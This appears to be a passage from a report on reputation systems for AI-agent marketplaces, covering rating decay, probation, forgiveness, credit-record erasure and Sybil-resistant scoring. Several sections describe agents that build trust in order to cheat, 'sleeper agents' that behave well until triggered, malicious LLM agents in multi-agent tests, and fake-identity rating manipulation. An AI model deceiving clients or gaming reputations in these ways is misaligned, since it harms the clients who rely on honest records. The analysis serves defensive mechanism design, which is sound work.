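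Exponential decay has a similar weakness. An agent with only bad ratings in Cairn has to wait for their total weight to fall to a level clients will accept. Doubling the number of bad ratings doubles the weight, which adds just one half-life, or three days, to the wait. An agent that cheats 40 clients in a day therefore waits three days longer than one that cheats 20, and the 21st offence adds about five hours.

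A mechanism could avoid this by making agents serve their exclusions one after another, so that every offence added a full exclusion. But false marks would also add up, and an unlucky honest agent could be excluded for a very long time.

### Why one rate rarely suits both jobs

The best fading rate for estimating an agent's quality depends on how often agents change, but the best length of punishment depends on temptations, lifetimes and errors in the record. Those factors have little to do with how often an operator updates its model.

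If an agent does one job a week and gets a new model every week, last month's ratings barely help clients predict the accuracy of its labels. For estimation, those ratings should fade within days, but a four-period exclusion would have to last four weeks. When an agent never changes, its entire record helps clients predict the quality of its work, but excluding it for that long after a false mark would waste years of good trades.

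One solution is to record the two kinds of evidence separately. Ratings of accuracy could fade quickly, or start afresh with each new model, while marks for taking money and delivering nothing could last as long as needed to deter cheating. This works only if clients can tell bad work from cheating. They can often recognize random labels as cheating, but a cheat has an incentive to make its labels look like honest mistakes.

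Aperjis and Johari (2010), in *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, looked for the window of past transactions that would keep sellers truthful under the widest range of conditions. They found that averaging ratings over a longer window tends to make patient sellers more truthful but sellers with higher-quality goods less truthful. A seller whose goods are usually excellent has more good ratings in a long window, and these dilute the effect of an occasional lie.

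Patience matters because a longer window spreads the loss over more future sales. Suppose each point of score is worth 10 cents per job. A single bad rating costs $1 per job for ten jobs with a window of 10, or 10 cents per job for a hundred jobs with a window of 100. The total is $10 either way, but it is worth less if it comes later:

| Discount factor per job | Loss with a window of 10 | Loss with a window of 100 |
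|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $9.47 | $6.28 |
| 0.95 | $7.62 | $1.89 |

If cheating gains $6, both the short and the long window deter the patient agent, but only the short one deters the impatient agent. This assumes that pay falls in proportion to the score. If clients instead hired only agents with no bad marks in the window, a longer window would exclude cheaters for longer and deter patient agents more.

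### Building trust in order to exploit it

A short record can turn cheating into a routine. Suppose clients see only an agent's last three jobs. Some agents are always honest, and the rest cheat whenever that is more profitable. As in the labelling example, an agent keeps 40% of the price if it does the work and all of it if it cheats, and the discount factor is 0.9.

A client who sees a betrayal knows that the agent is an opportunist. The client can still safely offer it a small job, because the agent wants to reach a clean record and the bigger job that comes with it. The closer it gets, the more it has to lose, so clients can trust it with more. If a clean record brings a $10 job, the largest jobs that an opportunist will do honestly are:

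| Jobs since it last cheated | Size of the next job | What the opportunist does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.15 | Works |
| 1 | $6.92 | Works |
| 2 | $8.77 | Works |
| 3 | $10 | Cheats |

After the fourth job, the cycle starts again. Three of the four clients know what kind of agent they are hiring and still get good work. They benefit from the agent's plan to cheat someone else, and their good ratings help it carry out that plan. The fourth client sees a clean record and can't tell the opportunist from an agent that has never cheated.

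That client is acting sensibly. It gains $5 from an honest job and loses $10 if cheated, so on average it breaks even or better if at least two-thirds of the agents with clean records are honest. Only a quarter of opportunists have a clean record at any time, so that condition is met if at least a third of all agents are always honest. The cycle could therefore continue indefinitely even if every client acted sensibly and understood how the market worked.

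### When a long record stops working

Keeping the full record prevents that trick, but reputations can still wear out when clients see all of it. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a long-lived player who deals with a series of short-lived ones. The long-lived player may be a "commitment type", which always acts the same way, or a normal type, which acts in its own interest. Its reputation is the probability that others assign to its being the commitment type.

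Clients don't see an agent's actions directly. They see a signal, such as whether the labels looked right, which is sometimes bad after honest work and sometimes good after cheating. Cripps and colleagues proved that a normal player, meaning one not committed to honesty, can't keep up a reputation for honesty forever if cheating would be the better choice in a single deal, because clients eventually learn its type.

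Suppose committed agents produce a bad result on 5% of jobs and opportunists on 30%. A bad result then divides the odds that an agent is committed by six. If clients think there is a 50% chance that the agent is committed, one bad result lowers that chance to 14%. If they think the chance is 99.9%, it falls only to 99.4%. An agent with such a strong reputation loses almost nothing from a single betrayal, so it is tempted to cheat a little, though enough small betrayals will reveal that it is an opportunist. An agent that has nearly exhausted clients' trust also has little to lose, since a bad result lowers a 1% chance to 0.17%.

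This result is about the long run, so a patient player can still earn a lot from its reputation early on. The result doesn't apply if everyone can see exactly what the player did. It also doesn't apply to the black-mark model, because all the agents in that model are alike and clients use marks only to decide whom to punish, not to learn what an agent is like.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need some source of fresh uncertainty about the player's type. A change of operator or model provides one. If there is a 2% chance each period that a new agent, equally likely to be honest or not, has taken over the identity, clients should never be more than 99% sure that the agent is honest. Their belief moves back towards 50% between jobs, much as scores do in Cairn and *ReputationChain*, so the next job matters again. Decay therefore improves both estimates and incentives when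 agents do change. If they don't, decay discards good evidence, and any client with a copy of the old record has a reason to look at it.

### Fading and missing information

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) bears on whether fading makes cooperation harder in general, because it separates two kinds of gap in a record. In its model, players meet in pairs, and one decides whether to help the other, giving a benefit, b, at a smaller cost, c, to itself. Those who refuse to help someone in good standing get a bad reputation, and others then refuse to help them.

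When some decisions go unseen and leave reputations unchanged, the condition for cooperation stays the same. If half of all actions are unseen, a refusal is half as likely to damage a player's reputation, but the damage lasts twice as long, so the two effects cancel.

It is different if the reputation itself is sometimes unavailable. Let f be the probability that a partner can see it. A player with a bad reputation loses the benefit b only when the partner knows about it, so the expected loss is f × b, and cooperation survives only if

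f × b > c

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 2, reputations must be visible more than half the time. That threshold falls if players can give up points to punish those known to be bad. If a punishment takes 0.5 points from the punisher and 4 from the offender, reputations need to be visible only a little more than a sixth of the time.

For an agent market, this suggests leaving a score alone when nothing new has happened, rather than resetting it to "unknown". But the model assumes that everyone agrees on each reputation and that players stay long enough for a bad one to be reassessed. It also requires players to help anyone whose reputation is unknown. In a market with free identities, that rule would encourage agents with bad reputations to return under new names.

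### Days or jobs

A mechanism can measure a rating's age in days or in jobs, and agents can exploit either. If it counts days, an agent can wait for its bad ratings to fade. Its operator's only real loss is the business missed in the meantime, which it can avoid by using spare identities. Under the four-period exclusion, an operator with five established identities can use each in turn and cheat in every period. It has to meet the newcomer's dues only once for each identity and can then use them all for years.

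The effect of an exclusion measured in days also depends on how often an agent works. For an agent that does 100 jobs an hour, an exclusion of four periods lasts less than two and a half minutes. That agent would miss 7,200 jobs in a three-day exclusion, but an agent that works once a week might not miss any.

Cairn's three-day half-life has the same problem. An agent that gets one perfect rating a week never quite reaches the 0.3 confidence needed for a recommendation, because each rating loses about 80% of its weight before the next arrives. But an agent that gets 100 ratings an hour, day and night, builds up a weight of about 10,000, so it can cheat every client for an hour and lose only about one point.

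If a record fades with the number of jobs completed rather than with time, an agent that has cheated can't improve its record just by waiting. It has to do more work. But a busy agent can do that work quickly. At 100 jobs an hour, a window of 100 jobs lasts only an hour. The agent can also fill the window with tiny jobs, or with faked feedback from clients who are its accomplices.

Jøsang and Ismail let feedback on more valuable transactions carry more weight, so that trivial ones don't have too much influence. Fading has to depend on value as well. Suppose an agent with a long, clean record of $10 jobs steals $1,000, and the bad rating counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 per job, 44 honest $10 jobs would reduce the theft's weight by 99% and bring the agent's score back to about 85 out of 100. If the record instead faded by the same factor with each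 $1,000 of business, the theft would take 4,400 of those jobs to lose as much weight. But the agent's honest record would last longer too, so the theft would lower its score only to about 89, compared with 9 under per-job fading.

If bad marks fade only as an agent completes jobs, an excluded agent can never clear its record, because it gets no jobs. A mechanism could require both a minimum number of days and a minimum value of honest business before a mark expires. This would prevent an agent from clearing its record by waiting idly or by quickly completing many tiny jobs. Distrusted agents would still need some way to find that business.

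### Agents that time their offences

An oscillating agent behaves well until its score is high, cheats, rebuilds the score and cheats again. If clients accept any agent with at least nine good jobs among its last ten, a labelling agent can cheat every tenth client forever, making an average of $4.60 per job instead of $4. Clients might put up with this, since they still gain an average of $3.50 per job. They would be less likely to accept it if the agent did nine $10 jobs and then kept the money for a $1,000 one. The agent's score would still be 90 if all ten jobs counted equally, but weighting them by value would reduce it to about 8.

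Agents that mix honest work with attacks are also harder to catch. *DART* (2026), a reputation framework for teams of language-model agents, reports a test with three malicious agents. One attacked persistently, and its reputation fell from 0.50 at round 30 to 0.057 by round 32, when the system removed it. The other two sometimes did honest work and lasted until rounds 41 and 50. The team's task completion rate fell to 87.6% during the attack and recovered to 99.8% after all three were gone.

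*DynaTrust* (2026) makes trust rise slowly and fall fast to guard against "sleeper agents", which behave well until a trigger sets them off. A single clear violation can collapse a score that took many good interactions to build. In a Beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9, an agent with a long, clean record needs 16 good jobs to get back to 90 after one bad rating of normal weight. If bad ratings count five times as much, it needs 30. An oscillating agent that waited to get back to 90 before cheating again would cheat about half as often, but an honest agent given a bad rating by mistake would also need 30 good jobs to recover.

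Hoffman and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between resisting oscillation and accepting newcomers or reformed offenders. The trade-off is less severe if clients can see more than the current score. An agent that cheats on every eleventh job may have a good score when a client checks, but its history will show the same dip repeatedly. Cairn stores every rating in an append-only log and summarizes how an agent's ratings have changed over time. A client can use the faded score to judge how well an agent works now, and the full history to check whether it habitually cheats once its score recovers.

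## Forgiveness and earned recovery

Decay raises a bad score over time, whatever the agent does. A marketplace can also choose to let an agent back in, either through forgiveness, which cancels or discounts a mark against the agent, or through earned recovery, in which the agent's score rises only through good behaviour.

Forgiveness can apply to a single mark. On eBay, a seller who has resolved a problem can ask the buyer to revise a negative rating (Binmad and Li, *Improving the Efficiency of an Online Marketplace by Incorporating Forgiveness Mechanism*, 2017). An amnesty cancels the marks of a whole group without examining each case. In 2012, Chilean credit bureaus had to stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, or 21% of the country's adults (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, 2018). An agent can earn recovery by completing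 a probation on small jobs, repaying the victim or repairing the bad work.

Forgiveness and earned recovery give an agent with exhausted trust different incentives. Suppose a marketplace announces that it will clear every record next month. The agent's identity becomes more valuable, but it will be just as valuable if the agent cheats again before then, so the announcement does not deter cheating. If the agent can recover only by doing good work, each new offence delays its recovery, so it has something to lose again.

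### How good a second chance can be

Let V_R be the value of entering a period with a low standing from which the agent can recover. Instead of recovering, the agent could keep its name and cheat everyone who still hires it, which is worth V_C, or its operator could take a new identity, which is worth V_N − c. The agent will try to recover only if V_R is at least as large as both.

If V_R is too high, agents in good standing have little reason to avoid the first offence. They stay honest only if g ≤ δ(V_G − V_R), which puts a ceiling of V_G − g/δ on V_R. The range for recovery is therefore

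max(V_C, V_N − c) ≤ V_R ≤ V_G − g/δ

This is a derivation from the earlier conditions for honesty and whitewashing, not an empirical finding.

For the labelling agent, good standing is worth $40, cheating gains $6 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the ceiling is 40 − 6.67 = $33.33. The floor depends on the market. The table assumes that clients will always offer an agent in low standing one $1 job per period, so an agent that cheated on every job would make $10 in total.

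| Market | Floor | Ceiling | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent names, every client checks scores | $10 | $33.33 | $23.33 |
| New names cost $1, newcomers get $4 for their first job | $33 | $33.33 | $0.33 |
| New names cost $1, newcomers get the full $10 | $39 | $33.33 | Empty |
| Permanent names, half of clients ignore scores | $50 | $33.33 | Empty |
| Permanent names, one job offers a $30 gain from cheating | $10 | $6.67 | Empty |

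In some markets, any standing good enough to keep an agent from cheating again or leaving after an offence is too good to deter that offence. Refusing to forgive wouldn't fix this, because the agent can always cheat or leave rather than accept a harsher punishment.

The width of the range is the amount by which the harshest usable punishment exceeds what deterrence requires. A market can offer second chances only if this amount is greater than zero. In the second row it is 33 cents, and raising the price of a new name from $1 to $5 would increase it to $4.33.

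### Probation

Suppose that after a black mark, clients give the agent only $1 jobs until it has done n of them honestly in a row. It makes 40 cents on each instead of $4. Its standing at the start of probation is worth

V_R = 4 + 36 × 0.9ⁿ

because 40 cents in every period is worth $4 in total, and the other $36 of good standing returns after n periods.

| $1 jobs required | V_R | Deters the $6 offence | Worth more than a new name at $33 |
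|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36.40 | No | Yes |
| 2 | $33.16 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | $30.24 | Yes | No |

Only a two-job probation works when operators can replace names this cheaply, but any length from 2 to 17 jobs works when names are permanent. If clients require 18 jobs, the agent does better by cheating on every $1 job than by completing the probation honestly, so its trust is exhausted even though nobody has excluded it.

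Probation must cost the agent at least as much profit as it gained from the offence, plus some extra for discounting. The minimum is two jobs, because the agent makes $3.60 less profit on each $1 job than on a normal one. A very patient agent that gained $60 by cheating would need at least 17 of these jobs.

Probation also costs honest agents much less than exclusion does. If 1% of honest jobs lead to a false mark, two probationary jobs fall about a cent short of deterring the offence, so clients need to require three. Under permanent names, an honest agent can then expect a total of $39.14, ignoring errors during probation, compared with $36.70 if a single mark meant permanent exclusion.

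Restricting an agent on probation to small jobs protects clients only if no client offers it a larger one. An agent starting a two-job probation would lose about $2.92 by failing the first job. That is enough to deter it from cheating to save 60 cents, but not to save $6 when a careless client pays it $10 in advance. Clients who ignore scores will also ignore a notice of probation, so the marketplace itself has to cap the size of the agent's jobs.

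Someone also has to offer the small jobs. Each client would rather let another take the risk, and in the Cairn simulations nobody hired doubtful agents once clients filtered by score and confidence. Under an older proposal, which Binmad and Li credit to Nathan Griffiths, a client hires the most trusted of the distrusted agents when no trusted agent offers what it needs. This helps only agents whose skills are scarce. A marketplace could instead guarantee the first jobs by refunding clients when an agent fails. If four in ten agents on probation failed, the refunds would cost the marketplace an average of 40 cents per $1 job.

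### Repayment and repair

A marketplace could instead cancel the mark when the operator makes up for the offence. Labelling the photographs late would not be enough. An agent that cheats and does the work one period late makes 10 − (0.9 × 6) = $4.60, compared with $4 for doing it on time, so if late work cleared the record completely, agents would do every job late.

Repayment works better. If the operator has to refund the $10 next period, cheating costs it $9 in today's money and gains it $6. This assumes every cheated client notices. If only half of them do, the repayment has to be at least $13.33 to deter cheating, which is more than the client paid.

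Cheap identities also limit repayment. If a new identity costs $7 in fees and newcomer dues, an operator won't pay a $10 refund to clear its old name. A marketplace that wants full refunds must make a new identity cost more than the refund.

### Random forgiveness and strike limits

The main evidence against forgiveness comes from Aperjis and colleagues, in whose examples random clearing of marks never beat a suitable strike limit.

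In the simpler of the two main designs tried, clients exclude an agent that gets a mark with some probability, then readmit it with another probability in each later period. Excluding fewer agents can have the same effect on payoffs as readmitting more of them. If agents survive each period with probability 0.96, excluding every agent that gets a mark and readmitting 10% of excluded agents per period gives both sides the same payoffs as permanently excluding 29% of those that get a mark. In the other design, an agent's whole tally of marks can reset to zero at random.

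Forgiving some marks at random helped both sides when a tenth of honest jobs received a false mark and the limit was one strike. But a higher strike limit without any forgiveness helped them more.

The model leaves out hidden differences between agents, whitewashing (taking a new name to escape a bad record) and the harm that excluded agents can do. Including hidden differences would often make forgiveness more harmful to clients, because erasing a mark would remove information about which agents are incompetent or dishonest. Including the other two may favour forgiveness, since the prospect of recovery could give an agent a reason to stop cheating and to keep the name whose history clients can see.

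The random rules also give an excluded agent no way to earn back its standing. Suppose a marketplace cancels four marks in five at random and permanently excludes the agents whose marks stand. If good standing is worth $40, an offender loses $8 on average, which is enough to deter an offence worth $6. But the one offender in five who is excluded has no standing left to protect, and so no reason to behave. Two jobs of probation would deter the same offence and give every offender a reason to behave. Aperjis and colleagues did not test a rule like that, so their results count against lotteries and unconditional amnesties more than against earned recovery.

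### When defection may be a mistake

A strike limit is lenient because it overlooks early offences, but it never forgives an agent that has reached the limit. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber measured leniency and forgiveness separately in an experiment with 384 people (*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*).

Pairs of players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. After every round, each pair had a seven-in-eight chance of playing again. In most sessions the computer reversed each choice with a probability of one in eight. Players knew when it had reversed their own choice, but they couldn't tell whether a partner had defected on purpose.

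The sessions with the largest gains let a player spend 2 points to give the partner 8. The researchers also ran these with fewer errors and with none:

| Chance of error | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Resumed cooperation after punishing | Cooperated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

Players were more tolerant when a defection might have been a mistake, and many later said this was why they had let the first one pass. Wherever the payoffs could in theory sustain cooperation, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. FORRT's database of repeated studies lists one successful replication in its entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

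Forgiveness was also more common when the gains from cooperating were larger. When cooperating gave the partner twice what it cost the player, 29% of players used forgiving strategies. When it gave four times the cost, 57% did. The share using lenient strategies barely changed. This fits the recovery range, which is wider when good standing is worth more.

However, some forgiving strategies are easy to exploit. Tit-for-2-tats, which was one of the most popular, punishes only after two defections in a row, so in a game without errors a partner can defect every other round and never be punished. That partner averages 7 points a round, compared with 6 from mutual cooperation, while the forgiving player averages 2. Tit-for-2-tats was not an equilibrium in any version of the game. It did reasonably well in the laboratory because few players exploited it, but an operator could run thousands of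 simulated games to find such a weakness and exploit it on every client.

By contrast, a strategy that permanently stopped cooperating after two consecutive rounds with a defection was an equilibrium when the gains were largest. This agrees with Aperjis and colleagues' finding that leniency can be safer than forgiveness.

These players also had a regular partner, whereas agents in a marketplace can choose among many. In *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) put people in groups of 12. Players could see one another's last five actions and could sometimes cut a connection or propose a new one.

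Cooperation fell when the actions on record might have been mistakes. When players could often change connections, this uncertainty made them slower to drop partners with bad records and more willing to connect with them. Defectors therefore stayed linked to cooperators, who never formed the close groups that had sustained cooperation in earlier experiments. Some players also exploited the uncertainty by defecting after a long run of good behaviour. The experiment varied the uncertainty rather than the forgiveness, so it can't show how much of the damage forgiveness did. It does suggest that tolerance is riskier when it lets a bad partner keep its place in the network.

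### Recovery through one good act

Models of indirect reciprocity, such as Kim and Murase's, allow much faster recovery. Each time a donor helps or refuses a recipient, observers label the donor good or bad. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight rules for assigning these labels, the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable when everyone shares the same labels. Under all of them, a bad donor earns forgiveness by helping a good recipient. Observers immediately relabel it good, and others start helping it again.

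In *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) searched a larger set of 65,536 rules, which could also depend on the recipient's previous label. They simulated 50 players with an error rate of 1%. Helping reduced the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Only about 0.2% of the rules led to help in more than 90% of encounters.

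The successful rules shared a pattern. A donor that helps someone with a consistently good record becomes good, whatever its own past. A good donor keeps its good label if it refuses to help someone with a consistently bad record, and loses the label if it helps them. The simplest rule that fits this pattern is "stern judging", which labels donors good if they help good recipients or refuse bad ones, and bad otherwise.

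One good act is enough for recovery in these models because refusing to help saves the donor only 1, while a bad label can make it lose 5 at the next opportunity. The labelling agent, by contrast, gains $6 by cheating and would make only $4 on its next job, so losing a single job would not deter it. Agents in different markets therefore need different lengths of probation, even if all the markets use the same reputation software.

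Stern judging also depends heavily on observers sharing the same labels. Suppose you think a recipient is good and another observer thinks it's bad. If a donor helps the recipient, the other observer condemns the donor, and if the donor refuses, you do. So one mistaken label can lead to further disagreements about other players. "Simple standing", another of the leading eight, avoids part of the problem because it never condemns a donor for helping.

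*Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) reports that, in simulations where players keep private labels and make mistakes, the leading eight norms fail to maintain cooperation against players who always help and players who never do. Earlier theoretical work, however, found that simple standing but not stern judging can be stable under these conditions.

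Clients who rely on different scoring services may disagree about an agent, so a recovery rule should count good work for any genuine client. If the rule penalised agents for serving clients with bad scores, an agent on probation could do a job well and see its score rise on one service but fall on another where the client has a bad score.

### A marketplace designed to forgive

Binmad and Li built a forgiveness mechanism for software agents that buy and sell. It uses five factors: whether the seller seems to have acted intentionally, its past dealings with the buyer, its apology, the severity of the harm, and how important the seller is to the buyer.

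The victim adds the scores for history, apology and importance, and subtracts those for intent and severity. Other buyers and other sellers make their own assessments using some of the same factors. A central program converts the three results to a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them, weighting the victim's at 50%, other buyers' at 30% and other sellers' at 20%. Buyers may deal with a distrusted seller if the total is above 0.5, but the mechanism can intervene only twice.

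The simulated market began with 50 sellers and 100 buyers and ran for 2,000 periods. Each seller started with a reputation of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and buyers distrusted any seller whose reputation fell below zero. In the ordinary market, a buyer matched with a distrusted seller could try up to three others, at a cost of 10 each. New sellers replaced the distrusted ones.

When up to 20 sellers failed in each period, the forgiving market completed up to 50% of possible deals, compared with 22% in the ordinary market. It also had nearly half as many distrusted sellers.

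But the simulation chose the failing sellers at random in each period, and the prospect of forgiveness didn't change how sellers behaved. A bad reputation mostly reflected past bad luck, so buyers that avoided sellers with bad reputations missed good deals. A buyer that ignored reputations and picked one of the original 50 sellers at random would have avoided the failing ones at least 60% of the time. The five forgiveness factors also had random values, so the simulation could not show whether they distinguish sellers that deserve another chance.

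The experiment therefore shows how much trade a market can lose by shunning sellers that have failed through bad luck, but it provides little evidence about deliberate cheating. Some of the factors would also be easy to exploit. The mechanism gives more credit for a prompt and honest apology, but a language model can easily write a convincing one instantly, whereas a refund is harder to fake. Giving extra weight to importance would let an agent with no competitors cheat more often than one that clients could easily replace.

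### Erased bankruptcies

Credit markets offer evidence on what happens when real records disappear. US law requires credit bureaus to remove a personal bankruptcy from their reports after ten years. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed people through that date. The timing was useful because the law set it in advance, regardless of whether a person's finances had improved.

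When the bankruptcy record disappeared, the former bankrupts with the best credit scores moved ahead of another 19% of the population on average, and the combined limit on their credit cards rose by about $1,800. Its removal had little effect on those with very low scores for other reasons, just as removing one negative mark would do little for an agent with twenty.

The improvement in scores was gone within a year, and by 18 months scores were lower than the original ones had predicted. In the larger of two samples, people whose bankruptcy record was removed eventually owed $8,208 more than their earlier scores and debts predicted and were more likely to be behind on payments. Musto concluded that lenders had extended too much credit because they lacked useful information. He compared these people with others who had no bankruptcy on record, so some differences between the groups may remain.

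Later studies support parts of this account. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* also found large increases in credit limits and borrowing after a bankruptcy disappeared from a credit report, but no effect on employment or earnings. Hidden bankruptcies still predicted trouble with credit, but not how people did at work. An earlier version of the paper examined Chapter 13 bankruptcies, in which people repay some of their debts over three to five years before a court cancels the rest. Removing those records also raised credit scores and borrowing.

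Bos and Liberman's *The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information* found a different effect on work in Sweden, where removing default records earlier made people more likely to have a job and raised their incomes. It also noted that the threat of losing work may encourage borrowers to repay. US employers appear to use a wider range of information when hiring, which could explain the different results.

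Erasing bad records can hurt people who never had one. In 2017 US credit reports lost all public records other than bankruptcies. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that credit card limits rose by 6% for people who lost a record, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted from groups where the records had been common to groups where they had been rare. This is what you would expect if lenders, unable to identify people with bad records, became warier of everyone who resembled them.

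### Why forgetting can improve incentives

Those drawbacks don't settle whether erasing records is a mistake, because erasure also changes how people behave. Elul and Gottardi (2007), in *Bankruptcy*, modelled borrowers who differ in quality and choose how hard to work. They found that the best law includes some forgetting if borrowers are patient enough and low effort isn't too wasteful. *Bankruptcy* (2008), a later version, explains that forgetting usually weakens the incentive to work hard before a default, because the punishment will be milder, but can strengthen it afterwards by giving the borrower a reputation worth protecting.

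As a rough example of how this could apply to agents, suppose that 80 of 100 agents are capable and 20 are not. Ten of the capable agents and 15 of the others have a black mark. A client who sees the marks should give a marked agent a 40% chance of being capable and an unmarked agent a 93% chance. If the marketplace erases the marks, the client should give every agent an 80% chance.

Suppose an agent's standing is worth $40 times the probability that it is capable, and a new failure would destroy that standing. Erasing the marks for past failures raises the amount a marked agent has to lose from $16 to $32 and lowers it for an unmarked agent from $37.33 to $32. If agents need at least $20 at stake to work honestly, erasing the marks gives the ten capable agents who had them a reason to do so.

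The same policy has two drawbacks. Clients will again hire the 15 agents that can't do the work. And if agents expect immediate erasure, they no longer lose $21.33 by getting their first mark, so the marks deter nobody. The best policy may therefore be some forgetting after a delay, rather than none or a great deal.

Elul and Gottardi also concluded that the government would have to impose such a law, since no lender would willingly give up useful information about a borrower, even if lenders as a group would gain from forgetting it.

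### What carries over to software

That problem is worse on a public blockchain. US law stops credit bureaus from reporting old bankruptcies, but, as Musto notes, it doesn't appear to stop a lender from using its own record of one. Every client of a public registry can keep a full copy of it. A marketplace can leave an old bad mark out of its own score, but it can't make clients or rival scoring services ignore it. A rival might attract clients by advertising that it counts the marks others have forgiven.

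Earned recovery is less vulnerable to this, because it adds evidence instead of hiding it. A client can see the old offence alongside the 15 small jobs the agent has done well since, and may reasonably decide to hire it.

The passage of time is also a weaker reason to forgive software than to forgive a person. Medical bills, unemployment and divorce often contribute to bankruptcy, and people can recover from all of them. An unchanged program that confuses cats with foxes today will still do so in ten years. Its operator might replace the model, but whether a changed model deserves a clean record is a separate question.

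A bankrupt person can't buy a new credit history for $1, so lenders can impose a penalty that lasts for years, whereas an operator facing a long probation may abandon the agent's name. Bankruptcy law also exists partly to protect people from ruin after a misfortune. That is a weaker reason to forgive a labelling agent, whose exclusion costs its operator only the income from that agent.

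## Fake identities and manufactured reputations

The labelling agent can get off probation by completing two honest $1 jobs for real clients. But its operator could open a second account, use it to hire the agent for $1, and post a glowing rating. The operator would only be paying itself, and two such jobs would return the agent to good standing without it labelling any photographs.

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities and presents them as independent. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) introduced the name, which comes from a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

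Fake reviewers can also shift an average. If the agent's score of 41 is the average of 20 ratings, its operator can raise it to 90 by adding 98 fake ratings of 100. Lowering the score of the agent rated 97 takes far fewer fake ratings. If that agent also has 20 ratings, three fake zeros reduce its average to 84, below the agent rated 88.

### Why a marketplace can't just count heads

Fake identities couldn't manufacture a reputation if a marketplace knew how many separate parties were behind its accounts. Douceur considered how a computer could find this out about strangers it meets only through messages. It could ask every identity to do something that one machine can't do many times over, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But if a small firm's laptop can barely solve the puzzle in time, an operator with 50 times the computing power can pass for 50 small firms. The marketplace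 also has to test every identity at the same time, or one machine can solve the puzzles one after another under different names.

Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones doesn't keep out fakes. If three vouchers are enough, an operator that gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority that certifies identities, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that no large system meets. An open registry, unlike a marketplace that verifies its operators, has no such authority, so its scores have to remain useful when some reviewers are fake.

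### Copying the whole market

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no scoring formula that treats all identities alike can prevent participants from using fake identities to raise their reputations. Traupman describes the vulnerable systems as those in which reputations would stay the same if the participants swapped labels. An average rating fits this description because it depends on the ratings and not on who gave them.

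An operator can defeat a reputation formula that uses only the pattern of ratings by copying the whole market. Suppose the operator's agent is rated 41 and the top agent is rated 97. The operator creates a fake counterpart for every client and agent, and makes the fakes rate one another exactly as the originals did. One of the fakes now has the same pattern of ratings as the top agent, so the formula has to give both the same score, and the operator owns an agent that ties for first place. More elaborate formulas of this kind fail in the same way. The only exceptions are useless, such as a formula that gives everybody the same score.

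However, the research agent knows which dot is its own and has never dealt with anyone in the copy. A score can use this information by starting from the agent's own position, and Cheng and Friedman showed that some scores of this kind resist Sybils.

### Following the flow

Maximum flow is the best-known example. Suppose the research agent has bought good work from agents B and C, which have in turn hired two labellers:

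| Client | Worker | Value of good work |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent | B | $30 |
| Research agent | C | $20 |
| B | Honest labeller | $12 |
| C | Honest labeller | $15 |
| B | Suspect labeller | $5 |

Each row is like a pipe from client to worker, with the dollar value as its capacity. A labeller's score is the most that can flow to it from the research agent. The honest labeller gets $12 through B and $15 through C, for a score of 27, and the suspect scores 5.

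Now the suspect's operator invents 100 clients that each report $1,000 of excellent work. The suspect's score stays at 5 because everything that reaches it from the research agent still has to pass through the $5 pipe from B. The operator can widen that pipe only by doing more real work for B, or add another by working for C.

*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) applied maximum flow to online marketplaces. It treated a purchase as safe if the flow between buyer and seller, through the network of past successful transactions, exceeded the price. Under that rule, the research agent would pay the suspect just under $5 in advance, but not $10.

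### Many small reputations

An operator can still get around that limit by inventing workers instead of clients. Suppose the suspect reports that it has hired 100 new agents and that each did $5 of good work. The research agent can send a flow of 5 through B and the suspect to any one of them, so each fake has a score of 5. Cheng and Friedman's definition requires only that no fake score higher than the suspect, so maximum flow still satisfies it. But the 101 identities together can collect about $505 in advance payments after doing $5 of real work.

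Stannat, Ileri and colleagues set a stricter test in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021). They divide the total score of all the attacker's identities by the score its real work would have earned under one name. In the example, that ratio is 505 ÷ 5, or 101, and with 1,000 fakes it would be 1,001. They call an attack strongly beneficial if the ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds identities, or if the attacker gains something without doing any real work. If the ratio stays below some fixed number, the attack is at most weakly beneficial.

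They proved that a strongly beneficial attack always exists if a score has a few properties that sound quite reasonable. Identities with no connections don't affect anyone else's score. Only the pattern of connections around the asker matters, not the names. And an agent that works for someone with a connection to the asker gains some reputation, which it doesn't lose when others do the same. Together these mean that every extra fake gets a score of its own and takes nothing from the others. (An earlier proof by Sven Seuken and David Parkes reached a similar conclusion, but it left out the cost of the attacker's real work.)

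Any defence therefore has to give up one of those properties. Stannat and colleagues require that the combined score of all the fakes linked to one attacker be no higher than a single fake would get alone. They add conditions for long chains of fakes and for attackers with several links to honest agents. In the example, the 100 fakes would have to share a score of 5. But so would 100 good newcomers that an honest contractor had really hired, and Stannat and colleagues acknowledge that some honest agents will get less credit than they have earned.

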